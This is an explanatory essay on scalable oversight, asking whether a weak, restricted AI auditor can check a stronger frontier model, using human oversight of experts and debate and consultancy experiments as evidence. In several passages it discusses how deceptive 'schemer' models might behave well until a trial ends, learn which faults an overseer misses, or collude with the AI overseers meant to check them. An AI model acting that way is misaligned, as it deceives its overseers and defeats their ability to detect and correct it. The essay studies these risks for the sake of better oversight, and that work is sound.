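# What human oversight of experts tells us about weak AI systems auditing stronger ones

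## Why human oversight of experts is used as evidence about weak AI auditors

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of that work is reading what the system produces, testing how it behaves, and deciding whether to rely on it. These checks get harder as the system gets better. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer can reliably judge a stronger system. The overseer can be a person, an organisation or another AI system, and it is weaker if it knows less or can do less than the party it checks.

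One proposal would give part of this job to an AI. Developers would build a restricted assistant, an AI system that they deliberately keep weak at dangerous tasks, and use it for alignment research on a frontier model, one of the most capable models of the day. The assistant would help design tests and training methods. It would also audit the frontier model, looking for mistakes in its work and signs of misbehaviour. The auditor would by design be worse than the frontier model at some things, perhaps including those it needs to check, so the audit depends on whether a weaker system can still find these problems.

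### Why developers might want a weak auditor

People are the obvious alternative, but there are not enough of them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith fears that AI labour will speed up the building of more capable AI while the work of making those systems safe is still limited by slow and scarce humans. He wants AI systems that can do alignment research at the level of top human experts, and he thinks building one is easier than building an aligned superintelligence directly. Such a system would not have to outthink the best researchers, because it would run faster than they do and developers could run many copies at once.

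Alignment research and ordinary AI research use much the same skills, so an assistant that can run experiments to make a model safer can probably also run experiments that make it more powerful. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a proposal to limit the most dangerous AI capabilities while encouraging the most helpful ones. Forethought ranks the ability to do AI research and development as the most worrying capability, because once AI fully automates that research, progress probably becomes extremely fast, and systems that are easy to control are soon replaced by systems that may not be. A restricted assistant fits this plan, and because it is weaker, it can also do less harm if it turns out to be misaligned.

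Developers can already remove knowledge from a model, at least in part. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering single tokens (the word fragments a model reads) instead of whole documents, as earlier work had done. However, a 33% fall means the models still had some of the harmful knowledge. Weapons chemistry is also probably easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns than AI research is to separate from alignment research.

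Little is known about how well such an assistant would audit a stronger model. Researchers have begun to test AI auditors, for instance on the 56 models with hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* (2026), but its main results come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than humans, and that nobody had yet seen how well current methods would handle it.

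People have overseen experts for a long time. Factory inspectors, bank examiners and aviation regulators check firms whose staff know far more than they do about the plant, the trades or the aircraft. Researchers have also recreated this situation in the laboratory by having laypeople judge experts' arguments. All of these overseers face a version of the problem a weak AI auditor faces, and some left records of what they caught and what they missed.

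### The ignorant client

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the pessimistic case in March 2023 in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

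Wentworth thinks this is what normally happens when people outsource thinking they could not do themselves. The expert may hand over something that looks right and conceal its problems. The client and the expert may each wrongly believe they have understood the other. Even a well-meaning expert may ignore the incoherent parts of the request without saying so, and guess wrong about what the client wanted. In all of these cases the client's ignorance limits the result, so a better expert does not help much. Wentworth complains that most schemes for automating alignment research try to improve the expert.

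The client also needs expertise to choose the expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who blamed the ugliness of American cars on managers whose bad taste kept them from recognising good designers. With AI, developers make this choice during training, when they reward answers that look like expert work. If they cannot tell expert work from a confident imitation, they will reward both.

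Worst of all, the client may never find out. Engineers usually get things right by trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which doesn't work when nobody can see what broke. In Wentworth's example, a user asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model produces whatever text usually follows such a question on the internet. A colleague with tools for inspecting the model's internals confirms that it is not trying to deceive anyone, and their boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody has lied, but the answer has nothing to do with whether the action is any good. Wentworth expects many people to spot this mistake, but he expects the real ones to be subtler.

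Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn the subject. He grants that better software interfaces could prevent some mistakes, but whoever designs the interface has to know which mistakes to prevent. He claims that a client who knows somewhat more will usually catch somewhat more mistakes. This claim can be tested on human cases. If he is right, oversight should get steadily worse as the gap in knowledge between overseer and expert grows.

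One reader objected in the comments that many things are hard to make but easy to check. President Kennedy could not have done the engineering for Apollo 11, but he could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the Moon and known whether to pay it. The iPhone was hard to build, but anyone could see that it made calls and played music. On this view, a client needs a result that a non-expert can verify, a reward worth working for, and experts who can do the work. Even the client in the sketch could have asked for a drawing, looked at it, asked for changes, and looked again.

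Wentworth accepted much of this, but answered that people can extend their ability to verify by learning the subject. The commenter suggested that an AI might propose methods of verification, leaving humans to verify the methods. Wentworth compared this to the client saying that she cannot judge lines but can surely judge somebody else's plan for judging them. He thought she should learn about lines by drawing some. The commenter conceded that alignment has no equivalent of looking at the drawing, since a bad solution can be very convincing. Their remaining disagreement was smaller than it first appeared, and was mainly about how much alignment work comes in pieces that somebody can already check.

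A later review of the post argued more broadly that validating an idea is easier than generating it. If this were mostly false, the reviewer said, someone who had really solved alignment could not convince others any better than a crank could. But the reviewer added that developers would have to move one step at a time, reflect at length on what the AI proposed, and have strong guards against deception, which nobody yet knew how to build.

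Critics of the principle make a counting argument that ignores how well a particular reviewer tells good work from bad, which can be measured. They argue that of all the ten-page alignment proposals that would convince a given reviewer, only a small fraction are correct, because correctness is a further and demanding condition. A search for convincing proposals would therefore mostly turn up bad ones. But this argument applies equally to human and AI authors, and to any reviewer who isn't nearly perfect, yet research fields with good reviewers do make progress.

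The answer surely also depends on the kind of work. Carlsmith distinguishes tasks with a clear numerical score, ordinary science with its experiments and mathematics, and conceptual research, where people can do little except think about it. He is fairly hopeful about evaluating alignment research that resembles ordinary science and less hopeful about conceptual research. Kennedy's Moon prize is an easy case, unlike an argument that a new training method will stay safe in a much more capable model.

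### The child and the company

Wentworth's client can fail even with an honest expert. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) had already described a client in a worse position. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the money and act as a parent, using interviews or work trials that the child designs, without résumés or references. Some applicants are "saints", who want to help. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run, or "schemers", who want the company for their own purposes.

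The child could ask the candidates to explain their strategies, but cannot tell which strategy is sound and may pick a bad one that sounds nice. If the child picked the candidate whose decisions are most like the child's own, the company would be run with an eight-year-old's judgement. A long trial period would not expose a schemer, who would behave well until the trial ended. In the analogy, the child stands for the people who train a powerful model, and the hiring process stands for training, which selects a model by its outward behaviour.

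Cotra says the analogy is imperfect, and one important flaw is that the child has less help than real overseers who know little. They can usually draw on references, rival experts, whistleblowers, courts, and the power to demand documents. The child might also limit what the new hire knows or is allowed to do, or get the candidates to criticise one another and check only the simple facts in dispute. In this analogy, a restricted assistant is something like a loyal twelve-year-old who sits in on the interviews. That is better than nothing, but it is hard to tell from the analogy how much better.

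### Errors, misconduct and two kinds of gap

An overseer may be good at finding unintended errors but poor at finding deliberate misconduct that someone is trying to hide. In Carlsmith's example, a manager whose review of an employee's code catches innocent bugs may still miss one that the employee planted and disguised. The manager can compensate for this if there is good reason to think the employee is honest, but it is harder to find good reason to think an AI is honest. Carlsmith also imagines a detective who believes an alibi because it seems too detailed and consistent for the suspect to have invented, an inference that fails if the suspect is clever enough.

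Misconduct can be easier to detect than honest mistakes. A system that cuts corners may well do so on easy tasks too, where people notice, but easy tasks won't reveal honest mistakes that appear only on the hardest problems.

Overseers also fall short of experts in two ways. One is an information gap, where the expert has seen evidence that the overseer has not. If the overseer is missing a file, for example, someone can close the gap by sharing it. The other is a skill gap, where the overseer could not fully assess the evidence even with access to all of it. Carlsmith's example is a large team of ordinary crowd workers asked to evaluate new research in string theory. He doubts that they would get far even if they had the whole paper, split the job into small parts and listened to AI systems debate the details.

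A restricted assistant could lack both information about the frontier model and the background knowledge needed to understand that information. Its developers can narrow the information gap by giving it the model's code, transcripts and test results. They cannot so easily supply the background knowledge that they deliberately removed from its training, and without that knowledge the assistant will understand little of some of the evidence.

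### Catches, misses and false alarms

Two numbers describe most of an overseer's performance. The detection rate is the share of real faults the overseer finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound cases the overseer flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, since an overseer who flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 pieces of work, of which 20 are bad. The overseer catches 60% of the bad pieces and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 good ones. That gives 12 catches, 8 misses and 49 false alarms, so only about one in five of the 61 flags is right. Someone then has to check all 61 to find the 12, and it is not obvious who could do that if the overseer is weaker than the model. The work that passes is still better than the original batch, with less than 1% bad (8 of 939) instead of 2%.

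If a share *p* of the work is bad, the detection rate is *d* and the false alarm rate is *f*, the share of flags that are right is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This share falls sharply when faults are rare. With 2 bad pieces in 1,000 instead of 20, the same overseer is right on about one flag in 43. Serious misconduct by a frontier model may be similarly rare, so even a false alarm rate that sounds low can leave the real cases hidden among many false alarms.

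Adding overseers helps only if they don't all miss the same bad pieces. If three overseers work independently and each misses 40% of the bad pieces, all three miss the same piece only 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so together they catch 93.6%. If all three miss the same pieces, they catch 60%, the same as one overseer. Misses can also be partly correlated. Suppose no overseer can recognise 6 of the 20 bad pieces, and each independently catches six in seven of the other 14. Each overseer still catches 60% alone, but three together catch about 70%, and adding more cannot raise the rate above 70%.

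| Who checks the 1,000 pieces | Bad pieces caught, of 20 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| Three independent overseers | about 19 | about 140 | 12% |
| Three overseers who flag exactly the same pieces | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| Three overseers blind to the same 6 bad pieces, otherwise independent | about 14 | about 140 | 9% |

The table counts a piece as flagged if at least one overseer flags it, so false alarms also accumulate. The individual scores are the same in every row, which shows that testing overseers one at a time is not enough.

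Overseers can miss the same problems because they had the same training, or because they all rely on documents that the expert supplied. AI overseers might also do so because they cooperate with the system they are supposed to check. Cotra reports that optimists think developers can reward models for pointing out each other's bad behaviour, so that even sycophants would help to expose schemers. Pessimists, she reports, expect most powerful models to be schemers, which have little interest in human approval and would gain more by working together than by informing on one another. If the pessimists are right, adding AI overseers of that kind would barely improve oversight.

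The 60% figure also assumes that the bad pieces are a fair sample of bad pieces in general. This is reasonable for honest errors, since the expert does not choose which mistakes to make. But a deceptive expert who learns what the overseer tends to miss can submit only faults of that kind, and the detection rate for that expert's work then falls towards zero, even though the overseer is no less skilled than before. Repetition can help the overseer, however. If a scheme requires five bad acts, and the overseer has an independent 60% chance of catching each, the whole scheme escapes about once in a hundred attempts.

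### What makes a human case good evidence

A case is useful only if we know the right answers and can score the overseers against them. An inspectorate that uncovers 12 frauds may have found 12 out of 20 or 12 out of 200, and its records will look the same either way. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know the right answers before they begin. Covert tests also avoid it, because someone plants a fault to see who notices. Cases that became famous after a disaster are weaker evidence of how often overseers catch problems, because they leave out the frauds that nobody discovered.

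Studies should measure both the size and the kind of gap between overseer and expert. A judge who has not read a document but would understand it lacks only information. Good results with such judges are weak evidence about an overseer who could read every page and still not follow the argument. Without some measure of the gap's size, such as how each side scores alone on the same questions, we cannot tell whether a weak AI auditor would be closer in ability to the frontier model it audits than the human overseer was to the expert, or further away.

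The expert should also be trying to deceive the overseer. Many studies of non-experts working with more capable AI mostly concern errors, including the sandwiching experiments, which use true experts to measure success. Other experiments assign someone the wrong answer to defend. This is closer to misconduct, but a volunteer with an hour to spend and a small bonus at stake is a mild adversary. Companies that hide a defect or a fraud from their regulator have far more to lose and may spend years concealing it, but in those cases the truth usually isn't known and the gap between overseer and expert usually hasn't been measured.

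## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Researchers can create experts and a weaker overseer by hiding a text from the overseer. Two people read a long story, and each argues for a different answer to a hard question about it. A judge, who sees only the question, the two possible answers, the arguments and the passages the readers quote, picks an answer. This is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It should work if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, because then the opposing debater can help the judge find the flaw in a bad argument.

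Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single expert. The expert argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, and the judge does not know which.

Most of the questions come from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, many of them old science fiction. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used a QuALITY question about the main concern of an alien ship that has carried off some humans. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides quote the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One side takes this at face value, and the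 other argues that the masters are probably bounty hunters, who would want their captives in good condition. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but the judge hasn't read it and no quotation can show that they are absent.

Judges in these debates are capable of answering the questions but don't have the text. People who have it answer about 89% of the hard questions correctly, so most judges could find the answer by reading the story. In one of the experiments, the same 19 people served as both judges and experts, so on average there was no skill gap. Background knowledge doesn't help much because the stories are fiction. Julian Michael, who led that experiment, explained in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that researchers use hidden stories as a substitute for real expertise because it is hard to design repeatable tests with real experts.

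### Two experiments that found no benefit

The first experiments let judges see some of the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers, who wrote a short argument for one answer to each question and picked up to three supporting passages. When a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned ten cents if it was correct and fifty cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges, 194 online workers, could look at the story for 90 seconds and earned most of their pay from correct answers.

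The passages helped these judges, but adding the arguments did not. On the half of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, judges were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with the story and the passages, and 72% when they also had the arguments. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

One possible reason was that neither side had answered the other, so the two-turn experiment added written rebuttals. Parrish and colleagues also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgement, and let them abstain. Judges who saw the passages but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong about 17%. Judges who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers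 rewarded judges more strongly for abstaining.

### Human debaters and human consultants

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story at all. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, and ran 413 sessions. The judge began each debate by giving a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and debaters then took turns, with the judge updating the probabilities each time, until the judge chose to end the debate. Debaters could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. Consultants got twice as much space, so that the judge could read as much argument in a consultancy as in a debate.

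A judge who gives probability *p* to the right answer, after choosing to continue *t* times, scores log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*. Before the penalty for extra rounds, giving the right answer a 100% chance scores 0, 50% scores −1, and 10% scores about −3.3. The rule rewards honest probabilities and severely punishes confident mistakes. Debaters score log₂ of the judge's final probability for their answer. These scores determined leaderboard rankings but did not affect the judges' hourly pay.

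Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. The debates were also 68% as long as the consultancies and took 2.7 rounds on average instead of 4. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges' accuracy did not come from reading most of it. But the result needed repeating, because the difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04) and the comparison was not perfectly controlled. The researchers added consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates.

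Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, so the detection rate for a lying expert was 60%. If about half of the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges wrongly disbelieved roughly 12% of the honest ones. A liar could not do better by saying nothing and forcing the judge to guess, because honest consultants have every reason to talk and silence would give the liar away.

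Michael and colleagues reviewed about 25 debates and about 25 consultancies that judges got wrong. In 52% of these consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A judge can ask for passages that contradict the consultant's answer, but if the consultant offers none, the judge cannot tell whether any exist.

The mistakes in debates look easier to fix. The honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of them, the judge had overlooked a clear argument in 38%, and the judge had stopped too early in 33%, either after a single round or just after changing sides. Some debates had more than one of these problems. The two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right.

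The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the expert and found no real difference in judges' accuracy between its debates (78%) and its consultancies (80%). GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

### AI debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made AI debaters more convincing. On each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of the model, which had not read the story, picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and a program checked every marked quotation against the text. The human judges were 21 workers who earned $35 an hour and had passed a training and selection phase. In the main test, they made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

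Human judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. They answered a different set of 24 questions, because the researchers could not ask the same people the same questions twice. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time in debates, 54% in consultancies and 48% with no help.

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when given the whole story. Debate therefore closed roughly 60% of the gap between a model with no information about the story and one given the full text ((76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48)). Consultancy closed about 13%.

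| Experiment | Experts | Judges | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges made 161 mistakes, which followed the same pattern as before. In 74% of the consultancies they judged wrongly, the judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the debates they judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Letting human judges ask the debaters questions did not change their accuracy.

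When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six human judges' verdicts on a question and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy in debate rose to between 95% and 98%. Six independent judges who were each right 88% of the time would reach nearly 99% by majority vote, so these judges seem to have had few mistakes in common. But each judge had read a newly generated debate, so pooling also evened out the debaters' mistakes. Pooling repeated verdicts from a single AI judge helped less. Its accuracy rose by four percentage points with three votes and did not improve with more, presumably because it kept making the same mistakes.

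### What happens when the experts get more persuasive

A more capable expert may also be better at misleading a weak overseer. To test this, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 AI debaters of varying strength, which argued both sides of each question. They gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often the judge picked its answer. The rating doesn't depend on whether the answer was right, so developers could train a debater for a higher rating without knowing the right answers. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself, and found that an AI judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

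The reason is clearer if we give each debater two ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong answers. If the first is higher by *R* points, the judge of a debate between two copies of the same debater should be right 1 / (1 + 10^(−*R*/400)) of the time. A gap of 200 points gives an accuracy of 76%. Persuasive skill helps the judge only if it raises the first rating more than the second, as it did in these debates. The stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations, and the text probably contains better quotations for a true answer.

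In consultancy, persuasiveness had the opposite effect. If the judge believes a share *c* of consultants who are right and a share *w* of those who are wrong, accuracy is (*c* + 1 − *w*) / 2. If the judge always believes the consultant, accuracy is 50%. The AI consultants were already good at defending right answers, so extra persuasiveness mainly raised *w*.

Part of this decline may be due to a gullible judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the AI judge had agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. They trained a more sceptical judge on human verdicts, and then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to persuade it. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training the consultants did not change it. So a more persuasive consultant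 does not always make the judge less accurate, but it does not seem to make the judge more accurate either.

These trends come mostly from AI judges, though Khan and colleagues also tested two weaker debaters with human judges, who were less accurate than with the stronger debaters. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) again found that AI judges tended to be more accurate when debaters used more persuasive strategies. In one of their runs, however, a family of strategies based on deception overtook the family based on rational argument in the last two of 20 rounds of selection. The debaters in these experiments may not yet have been good enough at lying to show what happens when debaters get better at it.

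### Why the opponent matters

An opponent could help the judge by rebutting false claims or by presenting the other side's evidence. Arnesen and colleagues separated these effects. With a single consultant, their judge was right 68% of the time. When they took one consultant for each answer, had the judge assess them separately and averaged the results, accuracy was 72%. Showing the judge both consultants' arguments side by side raised it to 75%, even though neither consultant had seen the other's. In a debate, where the two sides could reply to each other, accuracy was 77%.

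Most of the benefit came from having both sides and little from rebuttal, since debates with only one turn, where nobody could reply, worked as well as debates with two. This suggests that an opponent helps mainly by searching the story for evidence the first expert would leave out. Having an opponent may also discourage bad habits. During training, the debaters almost doubled the number of words they quoted, while the consultants seemed to quote less and nearly always repeated quotations they had already used.

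A restricted assistant that questions a frontier model on its own is in the position of the judge in a consultancy. To get the benefit of debate, its developers would need a second expert that has seen the same evidence and gains by exposing the first. Another copy of the frontier model would have the knowledge, but it might prefer to cooperate with the first copy, as Cotra's pessimists expect. The debaters in these experiments had no incentive to cooperate, because the researchers assigned them opposite sides and each could win only if the other lost.

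### How much depends on the quotations

In the debate, the judge can be sure only of verified quotations. Khan and colleagues gave AI judges only arguments, only quotations, or both. Judges did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judges less accurate because it gave the dishonest side more opportunity to mislead them. Without verification, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. The judge also has to pay attention to the verification. At first the AI judge trusted fake quotations as much as genuine ones, so the researchers had to rewrite its instructions.

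In the single-turn experiment, people had likewise benefited from the passages but not from the arguments. The early failures and the later successes therefore conflict less than they seem to. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen quotations from both sides. The later experiments compared debate with no help, or with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate can easily be better than either of these even if the arguments add nothing to the quotations.

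Michael and colleagues give three explanations for why the earlier attempts failed. Their own debates could always go on for another round, which made lying riskier. Their judges could ask questions, and they couldn't skim the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. The 2024 experiments count against the first two explanations, since neither extra rounds nor questions helped the judges. The lack of access to the story is probably the most important difference. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and notes that Kenton and colleagues (2024) found little benefit when judges had the same information as the debaters.

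An auditor of a frontier model would have some equivalents of a verified quotation, such as logs the model cannot alter or tests the auditor can rerun. These would help settle whether the model did a particular thing. They would help less with a claim that the model has no hidden goals, because that claim, like the claim that the story has no bounty hunters, says that something is absent.

The AI debaters also came from models trained to be honest, and they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues rewrote the debaters' instructions to make this rarer, but say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. The student debaters were better at lying than GPT-4, but Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have missed strong dishonest strategies. If so, some of the 84% accuracy came from the dishonest side arguing badly.

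## Debates about science and code, judged by laypeople and by weaker AI models

Quotations can show a judge the relevant parts of a story they have not read, but they cannot give a layperson the background needed to judge a dispute about nuclear fusion or about what a computer program does. Several researchers have therefore run debates in which the judge sees the whole question and the experts' only advantage is that they know more or reason better.

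### Laypeople and little-known science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues gave people and AI models the same task. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, mirror-image molecules and lab-grown embryo models. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then abandoned the idea as unworkable.

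Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each debater had to argue from a consistent picture of the world. One side of the supersonic debate therefore claimed that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, while the other pointed out that Concorde entered service in 1976.

The human results come from 507 people in five experiments. Each person chose a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then answered again. Participants were told not to look anything up. The researchers first asked them about the general topic (for example, whether supersonic aircraft exist at all) and kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about it.

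In the main debate experiment, accuracy among the 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy among the 80 judges fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

The debate judges' score rose from well below 50% to 57.6%, which is not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval around the final score runs from about 47% to 67%. The final score also doesn't differ significantly from the other group's 48.75% (a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.25). The evidence that debate had an effect comes from how individual judges changed their minds.

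Debate's advantage over consultancy was that judges who started with the right answer rarely abandoned it. Only 4 of 38 did so after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after consultancy. Debate was no better at correcting judges who started with the wrong answer. After a debate, 19 of 54 switched to the right one, compared with a slightly larger share, 16 of 39, after consultancy.

Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell slightly. High confidence was a better sign of accuracy after a debate. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, 61% were right overall, and 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75 were right. An organisation could act only on the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else. With a cutoff of 85, it would have to send most of them on, since only 28% of the verdicts had a confidence that high.

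These judges did far worse than the people who judged debates about hidden stories, who were right 84% to 88% of the time, probably in part because they had no verified quotations. They read two confident accounts of the history of aviation and could check neither. This made the experiment harsher than real oversight, since anyone with a search engine can look up Concorde in a minute. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are hard because the content is unfamiliar, and do not require long chains of reasoning. The judges' main disadvantage was therefore still a lack of information, though they lacked general knowledge instead of access to a single text. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves without having experts verify them, so a few of the "wrong" verdicts may have been defensible.

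### Several people instead of one

Carro and colleagues also combined people's verdicts. After the experiments, they sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, though the judges never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The increase in the after-debate figure amounts to two groups.

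This is about what we should expect from independent judges who are only a little better than chance. In the experiments these groups were drawn from, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after a debate. A majority of three independent judges this accurate would be right about 63% of the time, and it would take around 50 judges to reach 90%. Fifty people who read the same debate would probably do worse, because a persuasive false argument would mislead many of them at once.

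In another experiment, small groups of judges discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, but this did not improve their accuracy. It rose from 52% before the debate to 63% after it, and was 62% after the discussion, while their confidence kept rising.

### Judges who already have an opinion

An overseer may also have firm views about the matter in dispute. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. The judges could ask questions.

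Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Rahman and colleagues later added claims about climate change, and debate outperformed consultancy by 4% to 10%.

Judges changed their minds in much the same pattern as in the experiment on little-known science. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Experiment | Format | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
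|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |

In the COVID-19 results, when a lone adviser was wrong, judges ended up rejecting the adviser's answer only 37% of the time. Before hearing from that adviser, 61% of the judges had the right answer, so they would have done much better by not listening. Judges also rejected 16% of the lone advisers who were right. In the hidden-story experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges caught 60% of dishonest human consultants.

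Judges with mainstream and sceptical views of the pandemic started with similar accuracy, because a general attitude to the pandemic is little help in judging whether cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. After a debate, mainstream judges were right 71% of the time and sceptics 69%. The two groups differed more in consultancy. When a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer 40% of the time and sceptics 61%. People who distrust official advice may also be slower to believe an AI adviser, which would help when the adviser is wrong.

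### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave their science debates to eight AI models that scored lower than Claude Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks. The table shows how often each model was right before and after reading a debate, and how much its number of wrong answers changed.

| Judge | Before | After | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | −28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | −37% |
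| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | +43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | +45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | +30% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The paper's title is accurate for the small models but too negative about some of the larger ones. A judge that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 eliminated a larger share of its mistakes than people did. Claude Sonnet 4 had the same room to improve but seems to have got worse, so the high starting point can't fully explain the results.

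The five larger models also ended far ahead of the people, with scores between 79% and 96%. Any of the five would be a better choice for checking claims about science than a random member of the public. But they did well mainly because they already knew the answers, which would not help them with a claim that only the stronger model could assess.

A cruder problem with the small models was that they tended to believe whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 68% and 27%. The researchers showed each debate in both orders, which reveals this bias but does not remove it. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such bias in the version of the test where the researchers checked for it.

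### Simulated beliefs

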